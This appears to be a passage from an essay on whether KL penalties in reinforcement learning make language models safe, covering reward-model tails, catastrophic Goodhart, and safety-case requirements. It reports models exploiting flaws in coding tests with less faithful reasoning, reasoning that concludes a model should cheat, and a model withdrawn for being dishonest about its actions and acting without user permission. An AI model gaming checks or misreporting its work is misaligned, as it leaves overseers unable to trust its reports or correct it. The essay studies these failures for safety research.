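To find out whether real reward models have this problem, Kwa and colleagues tested one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. Rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. The results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. Llama's text is the more relevant test, since no developer would start from a model that picks tokens at random.

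Ordinary sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL of 13.35 nats and an average reward only about 0.02 higher than Llama's. (The paper gives 0.026, but the rewards it lists give 0.019.) Selecting Llama's higher-scoring responses would gain far more reward at the same KL.

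These results suggest that KL penalties on such models don't fail in this particular way. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, though, and a light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely but not certain. Independence is a bigger problem, because Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They describe a reward whose errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only on responses of middling quality. Selecting for very high scores then mostly finds middling responses with large errors. (The paper says the average quality of these responses tends to the overall average. By the stated distributions it should tend to one standard deviation above that, but it stops rising in either case.)

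Dependence could also explain the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with high errors tend to have features people dislike. They also mention that those particular reward models may have had heavy tails.

A bounded reward, such as a pass/fail check, avoids catastrophic Goodhart. But a wrong check can still reward bad behaviour, and clipping an unbounded reward can create new errors. For example, if a trading agent's reward is clipped at a fixed profit or loss, the agent gets no extra penalty for losses beyond that limit, even ruinous ones, and no extra reward for larger profits.

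Another option is to limit a measure other than KL. The forum version of the work, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, recommends limiting the largest ratio of the trained model's probability for an output to the reference model's, as in quantilization, because this limit keeps rare extreme rewards rare. A limit on chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, would also work if the reward has a finite variance. Both limits would restrict useful changes more than a KL limit does.

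### How much safety KL provides now

The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* starts from an impression that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score highly, while language models seldom do. One possible reason is that training methods have increasingly limited how much each update can change a model's probabilities. A model that has learned that carrying someone out of a burning building is good shouldn't suddenly switch to blowing up the building, unless something similar has worked for it before. The post treats this as a reason to expect fewer surprises, not a guarantee, and adds that ideally training would limit changes in outcomes rather than in actions.

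One reply was that KL mostly constrains individual sentences. It keeps the text fluent but does little to restrict long-term plans, so a model can write pages of natural-sounding reasoning that concludes it should cheat. The arithmetic supports this, because the choice to cheat may need only a nat or two of KL at one point in a long response. Many of the methods in the post also limit only the size of each update, not the total change.

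Experiments also support the reply. In UK AISI's *Preliminary investigation* (2026), models trained with a KL penalty still learned to exploit flaws in their coding tests, and their written reasoning revealed this less faithfully than that of models trained without the penalty.

A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* pointed out that a model can learn from extreme rewards only if it encounters them during training, so developers should be able to spot them as outliers. The post had first claimed that detection would be impossible, but the reply conceded that it would be difficult instead. The remaining concern was future training methods that people can't inspect in this way, such as an agent learning from situations it only simulates internally. For today's methods, the reader's suggestion is sensible and easy to implement, and a log of the highest rewards would reveal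 this failure much sooner than the average KL would.

A small change in an agent's action probabilities can have large consequences. For a car driving beside a cliff, even a slightly higher probability of a sharp turn can lead to disaster. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore limit changes in the situations an agent reaches instead of changes in its actions. That fits the aim better, but if the limit on situations is also a KL budget, heavy-tailed errors can defeat it in the same way.

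### What a valid claim would need

A safety case, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it, is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case could include a KL budget if it also established the following:

1. **A stated harm and threshold.** "The agent sends a user's password to a third party in no more than one in 10,000 sessions" is specific enough to test. "The agent stays close to a safe model" isn't.
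2. **A reference shown to be safe for that harm.** The event bound needs an upper limit on the reference model's own rate. Being a pretrained model, or an imitation of careful people, doesn't supply one.
3. **A limit on every relevant prompt.** An average over prompts won't do. For agents, the limit also has to hold whatever websites, files and tools return. Cohen and colleagues build this into their definition by taking the largest KL over all possible observations.
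4. **Total KL over the whole interaction.** A low average per token didn't prevent the teacher's silence.
5. **A justified upper limit on the KL itself.** A sample average can miss rare behaviour. One solution is to enforce the budget while the model writes, by computing the exact per-token KL and restricting the tuned model's choices before the running total can exceed the limit. Cohen and colleagues' policy was also unable to exceed its budget by design.

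A penalty in the training objective establishes none of these, even if its gradient is correct.

The password example shows how hard the list is to satisfy. Suppose the developer tests three million sessions with the reference model and finds no leaks. If those sessions represent real use, the reference model's leak rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence. Keeping the tuned model's rate below one in 10,000 then requires a budget of at most about 0.00036 nats for a whole session, which is so small that the tuned model would be almost indistinguishable from its reference.

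Testing the tuned model directly would take about 30,000 sessions without a leak, a hundredth as many as testing the reference model. The highest leak rate a budget allows is never below the reference model's own rate, so the reference model always has to pass at least as strict a test as the tuned model would. The budget could still save work if a developer has already established the reference model's safety by other means, such as long use under close monitoring, and wants to release many slightly different versions of it. It could also help if the harm is too dangerous to test for in each version.

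### What developers' safety cases rely on

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new processes that include safety cases, and stronger requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its safeguards include sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach, training without live internet access, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. It also describes teams of OpenAI's strongest models that try to break out of the sandboxes, but none of these measures is a limit on KL.

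OpenAI had earlier proposed that developers write a safety case before starting reinforcement learning on a frontier model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The report also describes an automatic pause in training if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, but it doesn't mention a KL bound.

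OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was also based on what the model did in tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model wasn't always honest about its actions and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. These examples all come from one company, and a KL bound could still appear in its internal documents or in another developer's safety case.
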